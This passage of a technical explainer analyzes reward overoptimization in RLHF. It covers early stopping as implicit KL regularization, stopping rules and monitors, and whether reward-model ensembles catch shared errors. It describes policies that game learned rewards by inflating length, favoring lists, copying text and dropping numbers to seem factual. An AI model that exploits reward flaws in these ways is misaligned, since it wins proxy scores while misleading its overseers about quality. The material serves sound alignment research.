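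Dropping the KL penalty is riskier with a learned reward model, as the collapse at a very small KL coefficient in Ono and colleagues' trial showed.

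## Stopping training early

A training run without a KL penalty can still end close to the reference policy if the trainer stops it soon enough.

### The same path with and without a penalty

The idealized update described earlier multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales. Starting from π_ref, T steps multiply the probabilities by exp(ηT · r) in total, up to rescaling, which gives the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/(ηT). A run without a penalty therefore passes through the optima for smaller and smaller β. The update is a form of mirror descent, in which each step maximizes E[r] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t), a KL-regularized objective with the current policy π_t as the reference. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020) analyzes early stopping as regularization for mirror descent more generally.

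A KL penalty changes how fast the policy moves along this path and where it settles, but it doesn't change the path. With r − β₀ · log(π_t/π_ref) in place of r, the policy after T steps is the optimum for a coefficient of

β₀ / [1 − (1 − ηβ₀)^T]

For η = 0.1, the policy at each step is the optimum for these coefficients:

| Steps | No penalty | Penalty with β₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
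| 20 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The penalized run settles at 0.5, and the unpenalized run reaches the same policy at step 20 before moving past it. A trainer who saves checkpoints can therefore get the policies for a range of KL coefficients from one run, whereas a sweep takes a separate run for each coefficient. The penalty's advantage is that nobody needs to watch the run.

On the ideal path, the average true reward changes with ηT at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward across the policy's own responses. True reward rises while this covariance is positive, meaning that responses to a prompt with higher proxy scores still tend to be better. It peaks when the covariance reaches zero, so that is the best time to stop. In the misjudged world of the four-response example, the covariance is already −0.63 under the reference policy, so it is best not to train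 at all.

### Where real training leaves the path

Plain policy gradient departs from the ideal path even with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response. It changes a response's logit in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − average reward), so the logits of rare responses change slowly even when their rewards are high. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy produces them with probabilities 10%, 70% and 20%. The best response at first becomes less likely, because the logit of the common one rises much faster. On the ideal path, the best response never becomes less likely.

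*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this effect can be extreme. In the problem it constructs, the base model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. During training, that probability becomes exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best response likely. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run isn't the KL-regularized optimum for any β. This could reduce or worsen overoptimization, since rare exploits also gain probability slowly.

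Language models depart from the path in other ways. The same parameters determine the probability of every response, so raising one probability changes many others, and the policy learns some prompts faster than others. The ideal update reweights every possible response at each step, but real training uses only sampled responses, and the sampling noise adds KL divergence without adding reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so T steps at the start of training correspond to a KL coefficient of about (standard deviation)/(ηT), which is smallest for prompts whose responses get nearly the same score.

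Early stopping also can't reproduce a coefficient that varies by design, such as Banerjee and colleagues' βσ², because training would have to end at a different step for each response.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a closely related equivalence. Suppose a trainer optimizes with coefficient β until the policy converges, makes the result the new reference policy, and repeats. After i rounds, the ideal policy is π_ref · exp(ir/β)/Z, which is also the optimum for the original reference policy with a coefficient of β/i. In the experiment, lowering the coefficient to β/i in each round worked notably better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference policy worked better still. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near the region where the reward model was found to be good in the previous round,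 which a lower coefficient doesn't ensure.

Huang and colleagues also recommend resets, because a strong penalty toward a recent policy makes each round easy to solve. But they aim for the highest reward and take the reward as given. Each reset lets the policy move further from the original, so with a flawed reward model, choosing the number of resets means deciding when to stop.

### The KL penalty in practice

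Gao and colleagues tested several KL coefficients with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger coefficient made the gold reward level off earlier, but the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same for every coefficient, as the ideal path predicts.

The proxy reward doesn't fit the prediction as well. At the same KL divergence, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. On the ideal path, equal KL means the same policy and therefore the same proxy reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the penalized policies must have differed from the unpenalized ones. The penalty seems to have made PPO more efficient at raising the proxy reward without measurably improving quality.

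Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Their experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can act like early stopping, but it tested only one pair of model sizes, so it can't establish that this always happens.

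KL divergence is a common stopping signal, but it can be unreliable when training also uses a penalty. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that in ordinary RLHF, KL divergence rose too high and then fell as training converged. A rule that stops training at a target KL may therefore trigger during the rise, when the policy's reward is lower than it would be at the same KL later.

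### A stopping rule with a guarantee

A trainer who knows roughly how much the proxy reward disagrees with the true reward can stop before the true reward has any chance to fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a rule for problems with finitely many states and actions. A single prompt with three possible responses is enough to show the geometry:

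1. A policy is a list of three probabilities, which is a point in a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same response. In problems with many steps, the list instead records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and the triangle becomes a solid with many faces.
2. The average reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function has one direction in the triangle's plane along which it rises fastest. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when their directions coincide. The angle between the directions therefore measures how much they disagree.
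3. Inside the triangle, the steepest route moves straight along the proxy reward's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too.
4. When a probability reaches zero, the policy has hit an edge and must turn to follow it. The new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's direction, and then the true reward falls.
5. Let φ be the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy reward's direction, and let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and true rewards. The true reward's direction is at most φ + θ from the movement, so the true reward can't fall while φ + θ is at most 90°. This is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ.

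The trainer can measure cos φ, the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved divided by the gain along the steepest direction, without knowing the true reward. Training stops when this ratio drops below sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, but its corollary is correct.) Below that threshold, further training would lower some reward function within the angle θ of the proxy. If the ratio only declines during training, as it does on the steepest route, the stopping point is the best one on the training route for the worst possible true reward.

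For example, suppose the proxy rewards for three responses are 2, 1 and 0, and each response starts with a probability of 1/3. The steepest route shifts probability from the third response to the first until the policy is (2/3, 1/3, 0). The policy then has to move along the edge, at 60° to the proxy reward's direction, so under the rule, training continues only if θ is at most 30°. If the true rewards are 1.6, 1.7 and 0, the angle between the true and proxy rewards' directions is 33°. The true reward rises from 1.10 to 1.63 on the first stretch and would fall to 1.60 on the second. A trainer who sets θ to 35° stops at 1.63. But if the proxy reward is exactly right, the same trainer stops at 1.67 instead of reaching 2.

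Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in grid worlds, a cliff-walking task, tree-shaped problems and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. True reward fell late in training in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it. The researchers had built both reward functions, so they knew the exact angle between them. If the angle is larger than the trainer assumes, the guarantee no longer applies, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no stopping rule.

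The protection cost between 10% and 44% of the attainable true reward on average, depending on the environment:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid worlds | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid worlds with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff walking | 44% | 42–44% |

In the random problems, a minority of cases accounted for nearly all of the loss. In cliff walking, the typical case lost over 40%. That is a large loss, given that four in five cases across the study would have had no decline to prevent. The losses were smaller when the proxy reward was close to the true one.

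The rule looks much too cautious for language models. An ordinary angle counts every possible text equally, including all the gibberish, so a sensible version has to weight each response by its probability under the reference policy. The cosine of the angle then becomes the correlation ρ between the two rewards, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' work, and the distance becomes the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If proxy scores are normally distributed and training follows the ideal path, the ratio at a KL divergence of K nats is

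exp(−K) / √(1 + 2K)

Training stops when this drops below √(1 − ρ²). That happens at about 0.5 nats for a correlation of 0.9 and at 1.3 nats for 0.99. In the invented curve from the opening section, gold reward peaked at 16 nats.

The rule may be more useful as a signal to collect data. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a training loop in which the trainer gets a better estimate of the reward whenever training reaches the threshold, then continues. They prove that the loop ends at the best policy if the estimates keep improving towards the true reward.

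### What to watch during training

Most people training a policy don't have a bound on the angle, and they can't use the proxy reward to decide when to stop because it keeps rising. If an ensemble already scores the responses, they can monitor its variance without any extra scoring. The variance rose in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs that optimized the ensemble mean. But there is no set level of variance at which to stop, and the variance stays low where all the members make the same mistake.

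*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a stopping signal with a natural scale. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector and learns to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. The method computes the mean and covariance of these vectors for the reference policy's responses, then measures each new response's distance from that mean, accounting for the covariance. If the vectors are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so the method can flag responses that would be among the most extreme 1% under the reference policy. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and this rise can serve as the signal to stop.

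The researchers tried this with Llama2-7B and an ordinary reward model, using GPT-4 rather than a gold reward as the judge. Stopping by the outlier measure improved the policy substantially and beat training with a KL penalty, both on AlpacaFarm and on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. In their other experiments, however, the KL penalty did worst on helpfulness prompts, where the InfoRM policy beat the KL-penalized one by 64.4% to 9.9%, compared with only 34.9% to 28.4% on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts. The advantage over the KL penalty may therefore not hold for a mixed set of prompts.

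The outlier pattern appeared in InfoRM's vectors but not in those of a standard reward model, so a trainer has to build an InfoRM model even if another model supplies the reward. The measure detects unfamiliar responses, which aren't always bad. GPT-4 identified exploits by looking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, and the distances separated these exploits well from normal responses. An exploit that resembles the reference policy's usual answers would probably go undetected.

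An outside evaluation avoids the need for any uncertainty estimate. *EvalStop*, the scheduler mentioned earlier, ends a job after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. The experiments simulated a shared computing cluster on which 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs:

| Rule | Correct stops, as a share of all stops | Overoptimizing runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
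| Stop at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The simulator generated all the training curves behind these figures from formulas, without training a language model. The paper names a test on real training records as the main missing validation. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end, apart from noise. The rule therefore only had to distinguish two kinds of curve that differ in exactly the feature it checks for.

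The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, so its false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF runs must be 100%. The reported 64.5% makes sense only if the count includes other kinds of fine-tuning jobs, which the rule never stops. On healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's false-alarm rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

More noise in the evaluation made EvalStop less reliable. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the score, it caught 88.9% of the overoptimizing runs and gave false alarms on 7.2% of the other jobs. With 0.12, it caught 69.6% and gave false alarms on 14.0%. Less frequent evaluation reduced the computation saved. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because two declines then take most of a run to appear.

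Real curves are probably harder, because they can be nearly flat around the peak. If quality has leveled off and each evaluation adds independent noise, three consecutive scores are in decreasing order one time in six. The rule would then trigger about half the time within six evaluations and 97% of the time within twenty. Stopping loses little if the plateau is permanent, but it loses any improvement that would have come later.

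Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can also overfit the evaluation. If twenty checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this bias, but it doesn't correct errors the judge shares with the reward model. If both overrate long answers, the judge will favor late checkpoints from a policy that has learned to write at length.

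Human judges avoid some of these shared errors but cost much more. Collecting 500 comparisons at each of twenty checkpoints takes 10,000 labels that could instead train a better reward model. The same labels can serve both purposes if people compare two responses from the current policy. The labels then show whether the proxy reward still ranks the policy's responses correctly, which is roughly the condition for true reward to keep rising on the ideal path. They also give the reward model new data on the kind of text where it needs it most.

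### One decision for every prompt

Even with a perfect signal, training has a single stopping time for all prompts. Suppose half of the prompts reach their highest true reward at step 200 and the other half at step 1,000, and let the gain on each prompt follow a parabola that starts at 0 and peaks at 1. The best common stopping time is then about step 231. The early-peaking prompts keep 98% of their possible gain, while the late-peaking ones get only 41%. The average is 69% of what separate stopping times would achieve. The early-peaking prompts largely determine the stopping time because their true reward falls quickly after its peak.

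This conflict occurred in the InfoRM experiments. With InfoRM as the reward model and no further regularization, the win rate on helpfulness prompts did not decline late in training, but the win rate on harmlessness prompts fell somewhat towards the end. Stopping early to prevent that drop could mean losing further progress on helpfulness prompts.

Removing each prompt from the training set when it reaches its peak would only partly solve the problem. The policy's answers to a removed prompt would keep changing, because updates for the remaining prompts alter the same parameters.

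## Whether uncertainty estimates track the reward model's errors

Unlike a single stopping time, penalizing rewards, reweighting gradients and scaling the KL coefficient can treat each response differently. But these methods need an uncertainty estimate that is large on the responses the reward model overrates. The estimate also has to be large on responses that only the trained policy produces, which don't exist yet when the trainer tests the reward model. The guarantee for subtraction assumes all this because it starts from margins that cover every error.

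### An error that every member shares

Suppose five reward models score a short answer 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and all five score a long answer 2. In truth the short answer is worth 1 and the long one 0. The ensemble's variance is 0.08 for the short answer and zero for the long one. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and β = 0.5, the rules lead to these policies:

| Rule | Probability of the long answer |
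|---|---|
| Plain training on the mean | 88% |
| Shrinking (τ² = 1, fixed baseline of 1.5) | 87% |
| Subtracting σ²/(2β) | 90% |
| Lowest score (WCO) | 94% |
| Tethering, coefficient never below β | 88% |
| Tethering as defined earlier | 100% |

None of the rules corrects the error. Subtraction and WCO make the result slightly worse because the only disagreement is about the good answer. Tethering does the most harm because zero variance sets the KL coefficient to zero, so the policy can move to the long answer without penalty.

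Members don't have to agree exactly for this to happen. Suppose they add an average of 1 point per 100 extra words, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between members. If an answer is ℓ hundred words longer, its mean score rises by ℓ and the variance is 0.01ℓ². UWO with λ = 0.5 then gives a reward of ℓ − 0.005ℓ², which keeps rising until the answer is 10,000 words longer. The variance increases with length, but far too slowly to stop the policy from writing much longer answers.

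### Reward models that agree on test data

The most thorough study of shared errors is *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and checking whether a news summary is consistent with its article. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

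The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores diverged on outputs that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35.

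Comparing models from the same pretraining run reveals only about half of the overestimate that models from other runs reveal, and less than a third for the two smaller sizes. This matters for the earlier experiments because the ensembles of Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed. Models from different runs can also share errors because they learn from the same preference comparisons, so even comparing across runs may understate the overestimate.

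Reward models do disagree more in some cases where errors are expected. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a workshop version of the study by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, describes best-of-n as promoting outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree. In reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries also became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs.

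### What the more diverse ensembles achieved

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five, either from different pretraining runs or from a single run with different fine-tuning seeds. A larger T5 reward model served as the gold model. These are best-of-n win rates against the starting policy, with reward models of 3 billion parameters:

| Reward | Reddit summaries (n = 64) | Helpful dialogue (n = 32) |
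|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. Subtracting the standard deviation usually made results slightly worse, though with the smallest reward models it helped a little on summaries (73.1% against 72.1% for the pretraining ensemble). This fits the earlier evidence that averaging accounts for most of an ensemble's benefit under best-of-n.

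Reinforcement learning was harder on the ensembles. The researchers trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient and kept the last checkpoint, so the runs had time to exploit the reward. The gold rewards below are for helpful dialogue with the 220-million-parameter reward models:

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Same, minus standard deviation | Pretraining seeds, mean | Same, minus standard deviation |
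|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At the lowest coefficient, gold reward fell for every kind of reward. It fell least for the pretraining ensemble, which also had the highest gold reward overall. Subtraction helped the fine-tuning ensemble at the two lower coefficients but hurt the pretraining ensemble at all three. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so the small differences mean little. The gap between the two kinds of ensemble at 0.025 is large, however.

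With the 3-billion-parameter models, policies trained against the pretraining ensembles kept gaining gold reward as the KL coefficient was lowered, even at the lowest value tried. However, the gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen them, rated the policies less favorably, and its ratings showed more cases where the win rate fell as KL grew.

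### Lists, length and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits and found five that the ensemble did not prevent:

- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long. In the comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
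- The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled.
- When the reward was factual consistency, news summaries quickly became shorter.
- Those summaries also contained far fewer numbers, since a summary with few details has few details to get wrong.

These tests used the mean of a pretraining ensemble, so they don't directly measure what a penalty would have done. A penalty might have reduced the lists, because only three of the five members led to policies that wrote them half the time. But it would probably have done little about the factual summaries, where every member led to the same behavior.

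The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Varying the pretraining seed changes how a model represents text but can't remove a bias that comes from the comparisons.

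### How well disagreement predicts error

Before Coste and colleagues ran their experiments, Gleave and Irving (2022) had warned in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that uncertainty estimates may not track a reward model's errors. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data, so they could calculate the exact error of each prediction and compare it with the ensemble's variance.

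The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. A correlation of 0.36 corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. If both quantities follow a joint normal distribution after ranking, about a quarter of the largest 10% of errors would fall in the half of responses with lower uncertainty, compared with half if there were no correlation.

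The reward models' predicted probabilities were still well calibrated. When they gave one summary a 70% chance of winning, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Calibration is an average over many comparisons, so it can be good even if the variance barely indicates which individual predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this. But the correlation between uncertainty and error was measured on summaries from existing datasets, none of them written by a policy trained against the reward model. Underrated and overrated responses also counted equally toward the correlation, although a penalty depends mainly on detecting overrated ones.

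*RewardUQ* (2026) compares newer ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varying scores
- a Bayesian linear head

Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap.

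The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. Write a for accuracy, and CT and CF for the shares of all comparisons that are confident and correct or confident and wrong:

score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

For example, a reward model with an accuracy of 80%, a CT of 60% and a CF of 5% scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57. The comparison also measures how far observed frequencies are from the predicted probabilities, and how far they fall outside the predicted bounds. The second measure can't detect needlessly wide bounds, because very wide bounds always contain the observed frequencies.

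The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs instead of a general-purpose one. Gains diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

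These results help a trainer choose a reward model, but the experiments did not include policy training. Even if a reward model's CF on a benchmark is only 1%, those errors may all involve the same habit, and a policy can then learn to use that habit in most of its answers.

### Offsets that preferences don't determine

Part of an ensemble's variance may not reflect error, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that this makes the uncertainty of a single score ill-defined, since even unlimited comparisons would not determine which of the equivalent solutions training finds.

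An offset affects each rule differently. Take two responses on which the members' real disagreement has standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, like the essay and the dialogue in the earlier example. Now add to each member's scores a constant that varies between members with a standard deviation of 3, independently of the real disagreement:

| Quantity (β = 1, τ² = 1) | Without the offset | With the offset |
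|---|---|---|
| Gap between the penalties σ²/(2β) | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Gap between penalties of one standard deviation | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| Reliability weights | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.07 |
| KL coefficients under tethering | 0.25 and 4 | 9.25 and 13 |

A variance penalty is unaffected, because the offset adds the same amount to both variances and a constant doesn't change the policy. A standard-deviation penalty distinguishes the two responses much less. The reliability weights become small and nearly equal, and tethering holds the policy close to the reference everywhere. WCO uses the minimum score, so if one member's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', it always uses that member's score and the ensemble acts as a single reward model.

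Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by centering the scores. They add a small multiple of (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each comparison towards an average of zero. *RewardUQ* calls centering crucial and often overlooked, though its own search for good settings turned it off for three of the ten starting models. During policy training, a trainer can also subtract each member's average score for a group of responses before computing the variance.

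Another remedy is to measure the variance of the difference between two responses' scores, which cancels any offset. Banerjee and colleagues did this for preferred and rejected answers to check whether their ten reward heads differed only by constants, in which case the variance would be zero. The variance was substantial on all four parts of the RewardBench benchmark.

This rules out pure offsets, but it doesn't show how much of the raw variance they cause. The variance of the difference also includes disagreement about how much better an answer is, even when all the heads agree on which is better. The ten heads also share one frozen language model and have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Even if their disagreement is real, it can fail to reflect any of the errors that come from the shared model.

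### Calibration on a moving distribution

Conformal intervals, such as those of Pan and colleagues, lose their coverage guarantee as policy training moves responses away from the calibration set.

Coverage can fail quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose all responses are equally good and the intervals contain the true reward for 90% of the reference policy's responses. The reward model overrates half of the remaining 10% by 1 point and underrates the other half by 1 point. With β = 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an overrated response relative to an accurately rated one by exp(4), about 55. Overrated responses then make up 75% of its output, and coverage drops to 25%, even though the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 1.7 nats.

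The standard correction gives more weight to calibration examples that the current policy is likely to produce, but the effective sample size shrinks quickly as that policy moves away from the reference policy. n weighted examples carry about as much information as n/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy from the reference policy. Since 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), 10,000 calibration examples are equivalent to at most about 67 unweighted ones when the KL divergence is 5 nats.

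Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that explicitly represent distance from the preference data. Xu and colleagues use such an estimate. Their reward model takes two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards, so offsets don't arise. It then divides this difference by a factor that starts at 1 and grows as the pair's features in the model get farther from those of the training data.

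The uncertainty factor was larger on two outside benchmarks than on the data used for training and validation, and the reward model's accuracy fell as the factor rose. This is encouraging for using the factor as a penalty on unfamiliar text. But none of those benchmark responses came from a policy optimized against the reward model. The distance is also only as informative as the features, so a bad response with familiar features would still get a low uncertainty.

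### Too large, too small or in the wrong units

Uncertainty estimates can rank responses correctly and still be too large or too small. The table gives the average true reward in the four-response example when the trainer's standard deviations are half or twice the correct ones. For comparison, plain training averages −0.37 in the misjudged world and 1.49 when the estimated rewards are right. The reference policy averages 0.25 and 0.50 in the same two cases.

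| Rule | World | Halved | Correct | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Misjudged | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Shrinking | Misjudged | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Tethering | Misjudged | −0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | Estimates right | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Shrinking | Estimates right | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Tethering | Estimates right | 1.62 | 1.01 | 0.69 |

Tethering performs worst when the uncertainty estimates are too small. With halved standard deviations, no response has a KL coefficient above β, so the policy gives the dialogue 68% of the time, more often than it does after plain training. Keeping every coefficient at or above β would prevent this.

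Overestimating uncertainty is riskiest when the uncertainty is subtracted from the reward, because the penalty then almost eliminates the uncertain responses. This works well here because the essay is both reliable and good. If the reliable responses were all poor, the policy would be left with only poor responses and could end up worse than the reference policy. An oversized penalty may explain why UWO left one of Ono and colleagues' policies worse than before training.

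Changing the units of the reward causes a separate problem. Doubling every reward along with β doesn't change plain training. It also doesn't change the effect of subtracting σ²/(2β), or of shrinking if the trainer computes τ² from the same scores. But UWO with a fixed λ becomes twice as strong relative to the rewards, and tethering becomes four times as strong.

Tuning λ can correct uncertainty estimates that are too large or too small overall, and Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked. But when every ensemble member makes the same error, their variance is zero, and so is the penalty at any λ. A stopping rule based on the ensemble's variance also misses shared errors, although it only needs the average variance to rise at the right time.

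### Asking a stronger judge

Instead of penalizing uncertain responses, a trainer can find out how good they are. Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs to a stronger but slower judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and use their 8-billion-parameter reward model for the rest. They compared this with sending the same number of pairs chosen at random:

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
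|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, using the judge on only the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs gave 86% of the improvement it could provide. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and detect small errors of content, using it on the most uncertain 44.1% gave only 69%. Many of the reward model's mistakes on RM-Bench must therefore have been among the pairs with low uncertainty, where style biases would be most dangerous for a policy.

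In policy training, each response's advantage is the average difference between its reward and those of the other responses to the same prompt. For an uncertain pair, the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's estimate of the difference with a large fixed value in favor of the winner, or zero for a tie. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs were sent to the judge based on uncertainty, and 28.5% when 17.5% were sent at random.

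These gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gave only 26.5%, worse than not using the judge, which suggests that chance differences could be as large as the benefit. The runs covered the prompts only once, and the paper gives no overoptimization curves, so it is unclear whether the judge would delay a later fall in true reward.

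A judge also can't correct errors in answers that are never sent to it. If all the uncertainty estimates are low for long answers, the judge receives none of them, and if it is also biased toward long answers, sending them wouldn't help. Sending a small number of pairs at random guards against the first problem. A random sample of 60 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one example of an exploit that appears in 5% of the policy's answers.

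Xu and colleagues also suggest having people label the most uncertain responses and adding those labels to the preference data. Retraining the reward model on the expanded data can correct errors that every ensemble member shares, because these errors become easier to detect as the policy repeats the same patterns. When 8% of answers are lists, about 15% of random pairs contain one list and one answer in another format. When half of the answers are lists, 50% of pairs do, so the new labels provide much more evidence about whether people like lists.

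It is less clear that the trainer should choose those responses by uncertainty. Gleave and Irving used ensemble disagreement to select 4,096 comparisons for labeling, and the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. They chose from existing summaries, so disagreement might work better for choosing among a trained policy's responses. Until someone tests that, a random sample of the policy's current responses seems safer, since it includes the errors on which all the reward models agree.
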